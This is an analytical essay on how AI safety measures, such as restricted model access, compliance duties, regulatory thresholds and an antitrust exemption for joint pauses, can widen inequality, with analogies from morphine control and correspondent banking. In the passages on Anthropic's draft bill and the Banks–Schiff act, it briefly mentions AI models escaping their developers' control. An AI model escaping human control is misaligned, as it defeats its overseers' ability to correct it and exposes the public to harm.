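# How safety and stability measures for transformative technology can widen inequality

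## What the measures are and how their effect on inequality is judged

A safety measure is a rule, restriction or institution meant to lower the chance that a technology causes large-scale harm. Examples include licences for new medicines, inspections of nuclear plants and limits on who may buy advanced computer chips. A stability measure is meant to keep a technology from upsetting relations between powers or the social order within a country. The two often overlap, since a government that fears a war over a new weapon has both safety and stability reasons to stop it spreading. Both matter most for a transformative technology, which is one able to change the economy or the balance of power as deeply as industrialisation did. The current example is advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

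A safety measure can make everyone safer and still leave some people further behind others. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that was very good at finding security flaws in software, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Developers therefore kept models of this class from the general public and gave them to a selected coalition of organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes the episode in its *Preliminary Report*. With help from such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, which made everyone who uses Firefox safer. But a bank inside the coalition could presumably also use the model to check its own private systems, which a bank outside could not do, so the better-connected bank's risk fell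 further. The panel treats the episode as an indirect sign that capabilities are unevenly spread but does not measure the gap, so the case illustrates how a safety measure can widen inequality, but not by how much.

### Five kinds of measure

Duties on developers let anyone build the technology, provided they test it, document it, report accidents or carry insurance. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union, for example, will have to report serious incidents. Meeting these duties takes staff time and causes delays.

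Restrictions on who may have the technology include export controls, user licences and restricted access, which means offering a capable AI system only to vetted users, or withholding some functions from everyone else. Restrictions meant to keep a dangerous technology from spreading beyond its present holders are usually called non-proliferation measures. The burden of all these restrictions falls on the people excluded, who go without the technology. For AI, timing matters a great deal because an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) can't be recalled after release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that restricted access is no longer an option at that point.

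Central control or monitoring gives one body control of the dangerous part of a technology, or the right to watch everyone who has it. For AI, this could range from a register of large data centres to a single international laboratory. The central body gains power over everyone else, whether or not it is accountable to them.

Deliberate slowing covers pauses, moratoriums and caps on the size of the next system. It delays the danger, perhaps until better defences are in place, but it also delays the technology's benefits. Who loses most from the delay depends on who would have benefited first.

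Treaties that fix countries' relative positions make a ranking legally binding. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 checked an expensive naval race by holding the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, but this also committed Japan to less tonnage than the other two.

Real measures rarely fit just one of these categories. US export controls on AI chips restrict who may have the chips, but they also slow the country they target. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the 2026 output of the Chinese firm Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems). According to Epoch AI, the controls block Huawei's most important ways of catching up. Chip controls therefore have some of the same effect as a treaty that fixes countries'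 relative positions, but without the consent of the country in second place.

### Inequality of what, and between whom

Most writing on AI and inequality focuses on income, or on income and power. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), for instance, limits its discussion of inequality to political power and wealth. That scope is sensible for a survey of AI's effects, but judging safety measures also requires considering protection from harm and a say in the rules, both of which these measures distribute directly.

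The same safeguard can protect some users less than others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A filter built to catch English-language fraud may also miss a mobile-money scam conducted in an East African language.

On who has a say in the rules, the panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Poverty is only part of the reason, since the panel also finds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the UN, wrote in the Hindustan Times in 2026 that taking part in a body is different from influencing its agenda. He was discussing a new Shanghai-based AI organisation that 29 countries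 had joined, but the point applies equally to bodies that Western governments run.

Political power includes the power to grant or refuse access. Akbaruddin argues that deciding who may use the strongest systems, and on what terms, increasingly confers power much as building them does. If so, a restriction adopted purely for safety also gives whoever controls access power that they can use for other purposes. Concentration of power means that fewer people, firms or states hold a growing share of decisions, force or wealth. It becomes far more serious when it is hard to undo, which is called lock-in. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to last for an extremely long time. An unfair licensing fee can be removed within a year, but a distribution of power may outlast the danger that justified it.

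A single measure can narrow some of these four inequalities and widen others. For example, a small country that accepts foreign inspection of its data centres may gain protection but lose some control over its own affairs, while its income stays the same.

Whether a measure increases inequality depends on which groups are being compared, as well as on which good. A gap can open between firms, between people in one country, or between countries, and a measure that widens one of these gaps may not affect the others. For example, a heavy testing requirement in California could ruin a local start-up and benefit a large competitor nearby without moving any money between countries. In the panel's reading of the evidence, AI itself may narrow the gap between weak and strong performers at the same task while widening gaps between firms, between countries, and between workers and owners of capital.

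The complaint that safety policy neglects inequality dates from the start of international talks on AI safety. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023), published the day before the first global AI safety summit opened in Britain, objected that governments were discussing malicious users and runaway systems but overlooking the divide between haves and have-nots.

### Incidence and the baseline

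Economists who study taxes distinguish the person who hands over the money from the person who ends up poorer. Landlords, for example, may pass a tax on to tenants by raising the rent. The incidence of a measure is who ends up bearing its burden or receiving its benefit, regardless of whom the measure formally addresses. An AI developer that has to pay for safety tests might accept lower profits, raise its prices, or skip small markets where the extra work would be unprofitable. Under the same law, the burden would fall on shareholders in the first case, customers in the second, and residents of small countries in the third.

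Benefits can also go to parties other than the intended recipients. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses remedies including better access to compute for lagging countries, which would make them less dependent. The panel adds that this would open new markets for suppliers, so part of the gain from helping poor countries would go to the companies that already own the machines. This is not a reason to withhold the help, but it would be wrong to credit all of the gain to the recipients.

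The baseline for judging a measure is what would happen without it. This is easy to confuse with conditions before the measure, and confusing them can reverse the verdict. Suppose the income gap between two countries is 50 when a rule takes effect and 60 five years later. If the gap would otherwise have reached 70, the rule narrowed it by 10. With AI, some widening is likely even without safety measures, because the benefits tend to go to places that already have advantages. UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said at the launch of the panel's report that benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist. The baseline must also include the probability of the catastrophe the measure is meant to prevent, and whom that catastrophe would hit hardest.

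The test that follows from these two ideas is short. For each group, take the expected harm that the measure avoids and subtract the cost that the group bears, both compared with the baseline:

$$N_g = (H_g^{\text{without}} - H_g^{\text{with}}) - C_g$$

Here $H_g$ is the expected harm to group $g$, the probability of the disaster times what the group would lose in it. $C_g$ is the cost the group ultimately bears, including benefits it forgoes. It can be negative, as when a rule shields a firm from competitors. If $N_g$ is below zero, the group is worse off in absolute terms. If $N$ is larger for the richer group than for the poorer one, the gap between them has grown, even if both numbers are positive.

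### Two groups and one risk

Suppose two groups are the same size, and each person in group A has 100 units while each person in group B has 40. Without the measure, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses half of what they have. The measure cuts that chance to 2%, so expected harm per person falls from 5 units to 1 in group A and from 2 to 0.4 in group B. The measure costs 2 units for each pair of people, one from each group, and the cases in the table differ only in who pays.

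| Who pays | Expected position of A | Expected position of B | Net gain of A | Net gain of B | Gap (A − B) | Ratio (A ÷ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure (baseline) | 95.0 | 38.0 | – | – | 57.0 | 2.50 |
| A and B pay 1 each | 98.0 | 38.6 | +3.0 | +0.6 | 59.4 | 2.54 |
| B pays 2 | 99.0 | 37.6 | +4.0 | −0.4 | 61.4 | 2.63 |
| A pays 2 | 97.0 | 39.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 | 57.4 | 2.45 |

When the cost is split evenly, both groups gain and the gap grows on either reading. When B pays the full cost, B would have been better off facing the risk without the measure. Yet the measure is equally effective and leaves the same total wealth in every row.

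The case in which B pays also shows how two groups can disagree about a safety measure while agreeing about the danger. B would lose 20 units in the disaster, so removing the 10% risk completely is worth 2 units to B, which is exactly what B pays. If the measure removes only part of the risk, B ends up worse off, while A, which pays nothing, gains from any reduction. B may therefore object to the measure even though it takes the risk seriously.

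When A pays everything, the gap in units still rises slightly, from 57 to 57.4, because A has more to lose and so protection is worth more units to A. The ratio falls, however, so a critic and a defender of the measure could each quote a correct number. A further transfer of only 0.2 units from A to B would repair the unfairness in this example by bringing the gap back to 57, without affecting safety.

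A safety measure's effect on inequality also depends on who the disaster would hurt. The more heavily it would fall on the worse-off, the stronger the case that the measure helps them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that the global South is disproportionately exposed to AI misuse because it lacks local means to withstand it. If the disaster took everything B had instead of half, a measure whose cost was split evenly would narrow the ratio from 2.64 to 2.57, though the gap would still rise from 59 to 59.8 units.

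Nobody knows the probabilities for advanced AI, so the test is mostly useful for showing which assumptions a verdict depends on. It also works better for income and protection than for power. Everyone's safety can increase at once, but one party's gain in influence over a decision is largely another's loss. A loss of influence should therefore be reported separately, alongside the gain in safety, and weighing one against the other is a political judgment.

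### Where the compute is

The starting distribution for AI is very unequal. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. The remaining 10% was in the rest of the world, where roughly four in five people live. The panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study by Pilz and colleagues, though press accounts often present them as the panel's own estimate. They show where the largest known clusters are located, not who owns them or how all computing power is distributed.

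Other ways of counting change the details but don't put the American share in doubt. Epoch AI used customs records to follow chips across borders and found in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which could amount to about a third of all the compute China has, so the uncertainty about China is large.

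Inequality between firms is also clearest in ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose figures do not cover every chip. Further up the supply chain, the panel finds that ASML has at least 80% of the world market in the machines that print the most advanced chips, as do TSMC in making the chips and Nvidia in designing them. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. A rule for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would therefore formally apply to a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, while more than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

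## Compliance costs that weigh more on small firms

A safety rule meant for the largest AI companies can hurt their smaller rivals more, because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's sales. A safety report on a new model takes about as much work whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. If compliance costs a fixed amount *F* a year and the company's revenue is *R*, it takes up *F/R* of revenue, a share that shrinks as the company grows.

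Suppose complying with a rule costs each company $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. If the small company earned a 20% margin before the rule, the cost cuts its profit from $10 million to $5 million. It can't easily pass the cost on to customers either. Its large competitor has little reason to raise prices to cover such a small expense, so the small company would lose customers if it raised its own.

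Some compliance costs grow with the size of the firm. A levy on revenue takes the same share from every firm, and the cost of handling user complaints rises with the number of users. Most duties combine such costs with fixed ones, and only the fixed ones weigh more on small firms. The cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities is probably mostly fixed, since the work depends on the model rather than on its sales.

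Fixed costs can also keep new companies from starting. A founder will enter a market only if the expected profit before compliance costs exceeds *F*. If compliance costs $5 million and the profit margin is 20%, the founder must expect revenue of more than $25 million. A founder who expects $15 million stays out, even though the business would have made money without the rule.

The effect on competition follows from the same arithmetic. Let customers spend *S* a year in a market that *n* equal firms share, each with a margin *m* and other fixed costs *K*, such as research. Each firm earns *mS/n* before fixed costs, so the market has room for

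$$n_{\max} = \frac{mS}{K + F}$$

firms. With spending of $1 billion, a 20% margin and $10 million of other fixed costs, 20 firms can survive. The $5 million duty cuts that to 13, and the revenue of each survivor rises from $50 million to about $77 million. The true fall would be somewhat smaller, because firms with fewer rivals can charge more, but then customers pay part of the bill.

### Apps and websites after the GDPR

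The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful test of this reasoning because it applies to companies of every size, anywhere in the world, that handle EU residents' personal data. The privacy law took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

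The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the losses were not confined to apps that few people would have used. Janßen and colleagues' explanation is that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. A developer sees only an estimate of an app's revenue, which is the true figure plus a random error, so a higher revenue threshold keeps out future hits along with flops. Average use per app rose for apps launched after the law, as the fixed-cost model predicts. The study estimates a long-run loss of 32% in consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay. That figure excludes any value users got from the extra privacy.

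The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. 85% named administrative burdens as a difficulty of complying, and 48% named additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the survey may understate the damage.

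The study gives stronger evidence for when the fall happened than for what caused it. Because the law reaches developers worldwide, there are few unaffected apps for comparison, and some other change in the app store around May 2018 could account for part of the fall. The law also cut income while raising costs, with 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reporting lower revenue. The main results count apps rather than companies by size, so they don't directly show that small developers suffered most, though this is a reasonable inference because an app with few users is the least able to cover a fixed cost.

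Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. Small vendors lost business through their customers' choices, regardless of their own compliance costs. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors. Janßen and colleagues also cite the drop in vendor use as temporary.

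Privacy law is only a rough guide to AI safety law. A developer that can pay for one of the world's largest training runs can probably absorb a few million dollars in compliance costs, which a two-person app studio can't. The comparison fits better where AI rules apply to ordinary businesses, such as the EU's duties on high-risk systems, which a small maker of recruitment software may have to meet. The vendor effect could also carry over if a hospital that fears liability buys only from a well-known AI supplier. For start-ups in poorer countries, getting chips and models is probably a bigger obstacle than compliance.

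### The burden on mid-sized firms

In US data, the compliance burden does not fall steadily as firms grow, as it would if all compliance costs were fixed. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses detailed data on occupations and tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The average share for 2002–14 was between 1.34% and 3.33%, and compliance wages totaled $239 billion in 2014.

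In the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share spent on compliance first rises with firm size and then falls, and is about 47% higher for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, a summary of the research, adds that mid-sized firms bear 18% more than large ones. Together, these figures imply that the burden on large firms is roughly a quarter heavier than on the smallest.

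Compliance may be most burdensome for mid-sized firms because of fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. Exemptions and light enforcement can shelter the smallest firms, but a growing firm loses that shelter before it can spread the fixed costs over a large volume of business.

The measure ignores spending on outside lawyers and accountants, although a Cato Institute research brief by the same authors cites industry surveys that put such spending at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. A bigger omission for judging competition is start-ups that never opened, since only existing firms have a wage bill. The light burden on the smallest American firms is therefore compatible with the fall in new apps after the GDPR.

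### Capture by strong rules and by weak ones

If compliance costs an established company 0.01% of its revenue and a challenger 10%, the established company may welcome the rule. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with millions at stake can organise far more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little, and one thing firms want from the state is control over the entry of new rivals.

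In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws closing American liquor shops on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who objected to drinking, and benefited bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally while the shops were shut. "Bootleggers and Baptists" now describes coalitions in which sincere campaigners lend respectability to people who profit from the same rule. An AI company can be sincerely worried about a risk and also profit from rules meant to reduce it, which makes its motives almost impossible to judge from outside.

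In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump questioned their motives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under Stigler's theory, industry leaders would instead ask for rules that they could survive but their challengers could not.

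The bills that large developers back don't fit very well with the theory that they support regulation mainly to crush start-ups. OpenAI favours a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. According to WLRN, the framework's safety component, the FRONTIER Act, would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources. A company that mainly wanted to crush start-ups would presumably prefer identical duties for everyone. This is only modest evidence, though, because a company might also back a mild bill to head off a harsher one.

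Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The usual complaint, that safety rules are designed to hurt start-ups, was not their main concern. They most often said companies gain influence through agenda-setting (15 of the 17 interviews), advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). The interviews don't measure how often capture happens.

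Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and AI companies might pay the evaluators. Anthropic replied that these were sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. Truthout is hostile to the proposal, and a high bar for an emergency shutdown can be reasonable if other duties apply below it. But if this were the main federal constraint, developers would be unrestricted in almost every ordinary case.

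The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still, because nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations had argued against relying on such promises in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The groups accepted that voluntary transparency was progress but argued that it reaches only as far as the companies allow. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

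The accord doesn't prove regulatory capture, since Trump had rejected guardrails on AI anyway and OpenAI says it would support binding legislation. Unlike a heavy uniform rule, it costs a start-up nothing. But if the companies don't keep their promises, the public continues to bear the risk, and the people least able to protect themselves bear most of it.

### Revenue thresholds

The usual remedy for fixed compliance costs is to exempt small firms. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, does this with two thresholds. Its main duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes nearly every start-up. Of those developers, only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers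 must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the $500 million, so a large company can't avoid the stricter requirement by putting its AI work in a subsidiary.

At the $500 million threshold, a duty that costs $5 million takes 1% of revenue, compared with 10% for the company with $50 million. Crossing the threshold still lowers profit at first. At a 20% margin, a company with revenue of exactly $500 million earns $100 million. Just above that, it earns about $95 million after paying for the duty, and it needs revenue of $525 million to earn $100 million again. A slow-growing company might therefore hold back sales to stay below the threshold. An AI company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through this range in less than a month, so the incentive to hold back probably matters little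 at the frontier. But a threshold still shifts the relative burden towards companies just above it, which could produce the pattern that Trebbi and colleagues found.

The more serious objection is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with rich investors can train a very capable model before it has sold anything, and a developer that gives its model away may never earn much from it. A threshold based on the model's abilities would close this gap. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill that takes this approach, the FRONTIER Act, which would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Its obligations would depend on what a system can do and would be lightest for companies that only use other developers' tools. But under a capability threshold, a small developer with a dangerous model would again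 face most of the fixed cost. Publicly funded testing could cover part of that cost without exempting the model.

### An antitrust exemption for safety work

Large developers may also want to coordinate their safety measures, which raises a different worry for small firms. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pact to slow AI development as such an agreement, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it.

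In July 2026 U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about a defined set of security risks, including foreign theft of models, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, but they wouldn't need approval, and the notice would stay secret. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk.

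The case for joint delays is that a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so each may carry on even if all would rather stop. But the bill's supporters talk mostly about sharing information. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), doesn't mention agreed delays. In it, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies would lose their excuse for staying silent about threats. The announcement also includes endorsements from Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

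The antitrust exemption may be unnecessary for information-sharing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, says the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. NDTV Profit reports that even OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on release timing or the pace of development, so the exemption would matter most there.

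Critics also see the greatest danger to competition in delays. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that AI companies seemed to be asking for barriers to entry, which he called "moat digging". Some smaller technology companies share the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The criticism is stronger against some kinds of delay than others. If only the leaders slow down, smaller rivals gain time to catch up. But an agreement to limit who may use the leaders' models could do real harm, because many small companies build their products on those models.

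The bill's wording partly supports this worry. Its sponsors say that it explicitly prohibits price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct, but that prohibition refers only to information sharing. For agreed delays and limits on use, the main protection is the requirement that safety be their exclusive purpose. An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered more protection. It required notice to the FTC as well and let either agency sue companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The U.S. Senate text drops both provisions. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if their agreement was likely to increase the overall security risk.

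A panel of antitrust specialists assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposes an antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints the panel's anonymous answers without counting them, but the most common view is that existing law is sufficient and that guidance from the agencies would help. One specialist says industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

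Several of the specialists suggest business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. These letters would protect smaller firms better than a secret notice, since officials would examine the plan before it took effect. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so a company that joined a pause could still be sued. The Banks–Schiff proposal has moved with the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a place in the bill for a narrow exemption earlier in the year.

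## Over-cautious gatekeepers: pain medicine and international banking

Fixed compliance costs hurt small customers as well as small firms. Many safety rules rely on intermediaries, such as banks, pharmacists and importers, to keep dangerous things away from people who would misuse them. A bank may have to pay an enormous fine if it lets a drug cartel launder money, but loses only one customer's business if it turns away an honest person. It therefore has a reason to refuse many people who pose almost no danger.

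Let *m* be the yearly profit (the margin) that a client brings in before safety checks, *k* the yearly cost of checking that client, *p* the chance that the client causes a violation anyway, and *L* what the violation would cost the bank. The bank keeps the client only if

$$m > k + pL$$

Suppose checks on an account cost a bank $30,000 a year, and the account has a 0.01% chance each year of a violation that would cost the bank $500 million. The expected penalty is $50,000 a year, so the account is worth keeping only if it earns the bank more than $80,000 a year. The bank therefore closes an account that earns it $40,000, which it would have kept without the penalty, and keeps an equally risky one that earns it $400,000.

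The rule also sorts clients poorly by risk. The bank would drop the small account if the chance of a violation exceeded 0.002%, but would keep the large one at a chance of up to 0.074%. The large client could therefore be almost 37 times as risky as a small client at the cutoff and still keep its account.

A small client could offer to pay more. Suppose the $40,000 account belongs to a company through which migrants send home $2 million a year. Another $40,000 in fees would bring the account up to the bank's threshold, but if the company passed those fees on, migrants would pay an extra 2% of the amount they send. They would then bear a cost that the law places on the bank.

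Even if the fine matches the harm a violation does to the public, the bank refuses some clients who are worth serving. Let *H* be that harm, and *v* the account's value to the client and others beyond what the bank earns from it. Society gains from the account if *m* + *v* > *k* + *pH*, but the bank doesn't count *v*. A fine far below *H*, though, may leave the bank too lax.

### Morphine under the 1961 convention

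The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 is the main treaty on opium-based drugs, including morphine. Its parties wanted to stop trafficking while keeping these drugs available for medicine. Governments must license the trade, require prescriptions and send yearly estimates of their medical needs to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the treaty. The estimates limit how much a country may import.

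Several gatekeepers therefore stand between the factory and the patient. An official who approves a shipment that is later sold illegally may lose their job or go to prison, while one who approves too little probably faces no consequences. Doctors and pharmacists have similar reasons for caution. Morphine is also cheap, so selling it brings little profit to offset the risk.

Very little of the world's opioid supply reaches poor countries. The Lancet Commission's *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (2017) found that countries together distributed an average of 298.5 tonnes of opioids a year in 2010–13, in morphine equivalent. Low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes, or about 0.03%, and the poorest half of the world's population received less than 1%. The poorest tenth of countries received about 10 milligrams a year for each patient who needed palliative care,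 compared with an estimated need of 2,170 milligrams, according to Devpolicy Blog's *The inequality of pain* (2018).

The gap has since narrowed but remains very large. Between 2015 and 2024, the supply of medical opioids per person rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries and fell by 15% in high-income ones, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Opioids for Medical Use*. Poorer countries still had less than 6% of the rich countries' level in 2024, up from less than 1.5% in 2015. If rich countries had 100 units per person in 2015, they had 85 in 2024, while poorer countries went from about 1.4 to about 5. Most of the narrowing in absolute terms therefore came from the fall in rich countries.

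Some places are also served far worse than the average suggests. According to the UN's latest World Drug Report, cited in *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (Anderson, 2026), West and Central Africa had 25 standard daily doses per million people, compared with nearly 18,000 in high-income countries. A rise in medical opioids does not necessarily mean better pain relief either. About a third of the world's medical supply in 2024 consisted of opioid preparations of a kind often found in cough syrups. The supply of opioids used only for moderate to severe pain fell by a third between 2012 and 2024, according to UNODC.

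### Control, poverty and weak health systems

A poor country without drug controls might still have little morphine, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much harm the controls do. A shortage of raw material doesn't explain the gap. INCB (2026) suggests that part of it may arise because some governments' estimates understate their medical needs. If a ministry bases each year's estimate on the previous year's use, a low estimate keeps imports low, few doctors learn to prescribe morphine, and both use and the next estimate stay low.

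Differences in wealth only partly explain differences in opioid use. Prensa Latina's *WHO warns of unequal access to morphine for medical use* (2023) summarises a World Health Organization (WHO) study which found that countries of similar wealth use very different amounts of morphine, and that the differences don't follow medical need. *Challenges for Developing Palliative Care Services in Resource-Limited Settings of Kazakhstan* reports that in 2021 Kazakhstan used 1.31 milligrams of opioids per person and Germany 480. Germany used more than 360 times as much per person, while its income per person is only about four times Kazakhstan's.

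The cost of morphine also seems unlikely to be the main barrier, at least in middle-income countries. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Russia, have 52% of the world's unmet need for morphine. Meeting it could cost them well under 0.01% of their health spending, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). In low-income countries, a basic package of palliative care, including staff, would cost about $2.40 per person a year. That is cheap by most standards but could be an obstacle for a country with a very small health budget.

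The effects of weak health systems are harder to separate from those of drug control. *Situational analysis of the quality of palliative care services across India* reports that more than 80% of the palliative care centres surveyed couldn't guarantee an uninterrupted supply of oral morphine. These are specialist centres, so ignorance of morphine's uses is unlikely to be the main reason, but either a licensing delay or a badly run warehouse could explain the result. Anderson lists weak supply chains and untrained health workers as barriers to access alongside fear of addiction, and quotes the UN report's warning that manufacturers may avoid morphine if they see it as unprofitable.

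The fear of addiction has a basis. North America's opioid epidemic killed nearly a million people between 2000 and 2020, and Anderson traces its start to easy access to the prescription painkiller OxyContin. According to the UN report, the epidemic has probably also raised concern about misuse in other countries. If so, overprescribing in rich countries has made gatekeepers more cautious in places where patients get almost no opioid pain medicine.

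Uganda shows how much a poor country can do without leaving the treaty. Civil society groups worked with the health authorities and police to train health workers to use oral morphine, which the country makes locally. Ebtesam Ahmed of the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care described the programme at a UN drug policy meeting (CND Blog, 2025). Cooperation with the police probably lowered the penalty that health workers expected, and local production made supply less dependent on foreign manufacturers' profits.

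On this evidence, the treaty itself doesn't prevent adequate pain relief. The way governments and professionals apply it probably causes much of the untreated pain in middle-income countries, which could easily afford the drug. In the poorest countries, lighter rules would achieve little without money, training and reliable deliveries. No one has convincingly estimated how much each cause contributes.

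### Correspondent banks and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded, sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It evaluates countries and publishes a black list of high-risk countries that are not cooperating and a grey list of countries that have serious weaknesses but are working with FATF to fix them. Grey-listing doesn't formally restrict any transactions, so any damage comes from how banks and investors react.

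International payments depend heavily on correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another. A small bank in the Caribbean, for example, can offer its customers dollar payments through an account at a large bank in New York. The New York bank treats the Caribbean bank as a single client, and weighs its profit from the account against the cost of checks and the expected penalty. If it closes the account, every customer of the Caribbean bank may lose access to dollar payments at once.

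Since 2015, two international bodies, the Financial Stability Board and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, have documented a persistent decline in correspondent banking relationships and growing concentration among those that remain. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, connects this decline with "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups of clients rather than assess them one by one. Grey-listing a country encourages de-risking by making its clients, including honest ones, more expensive to check.

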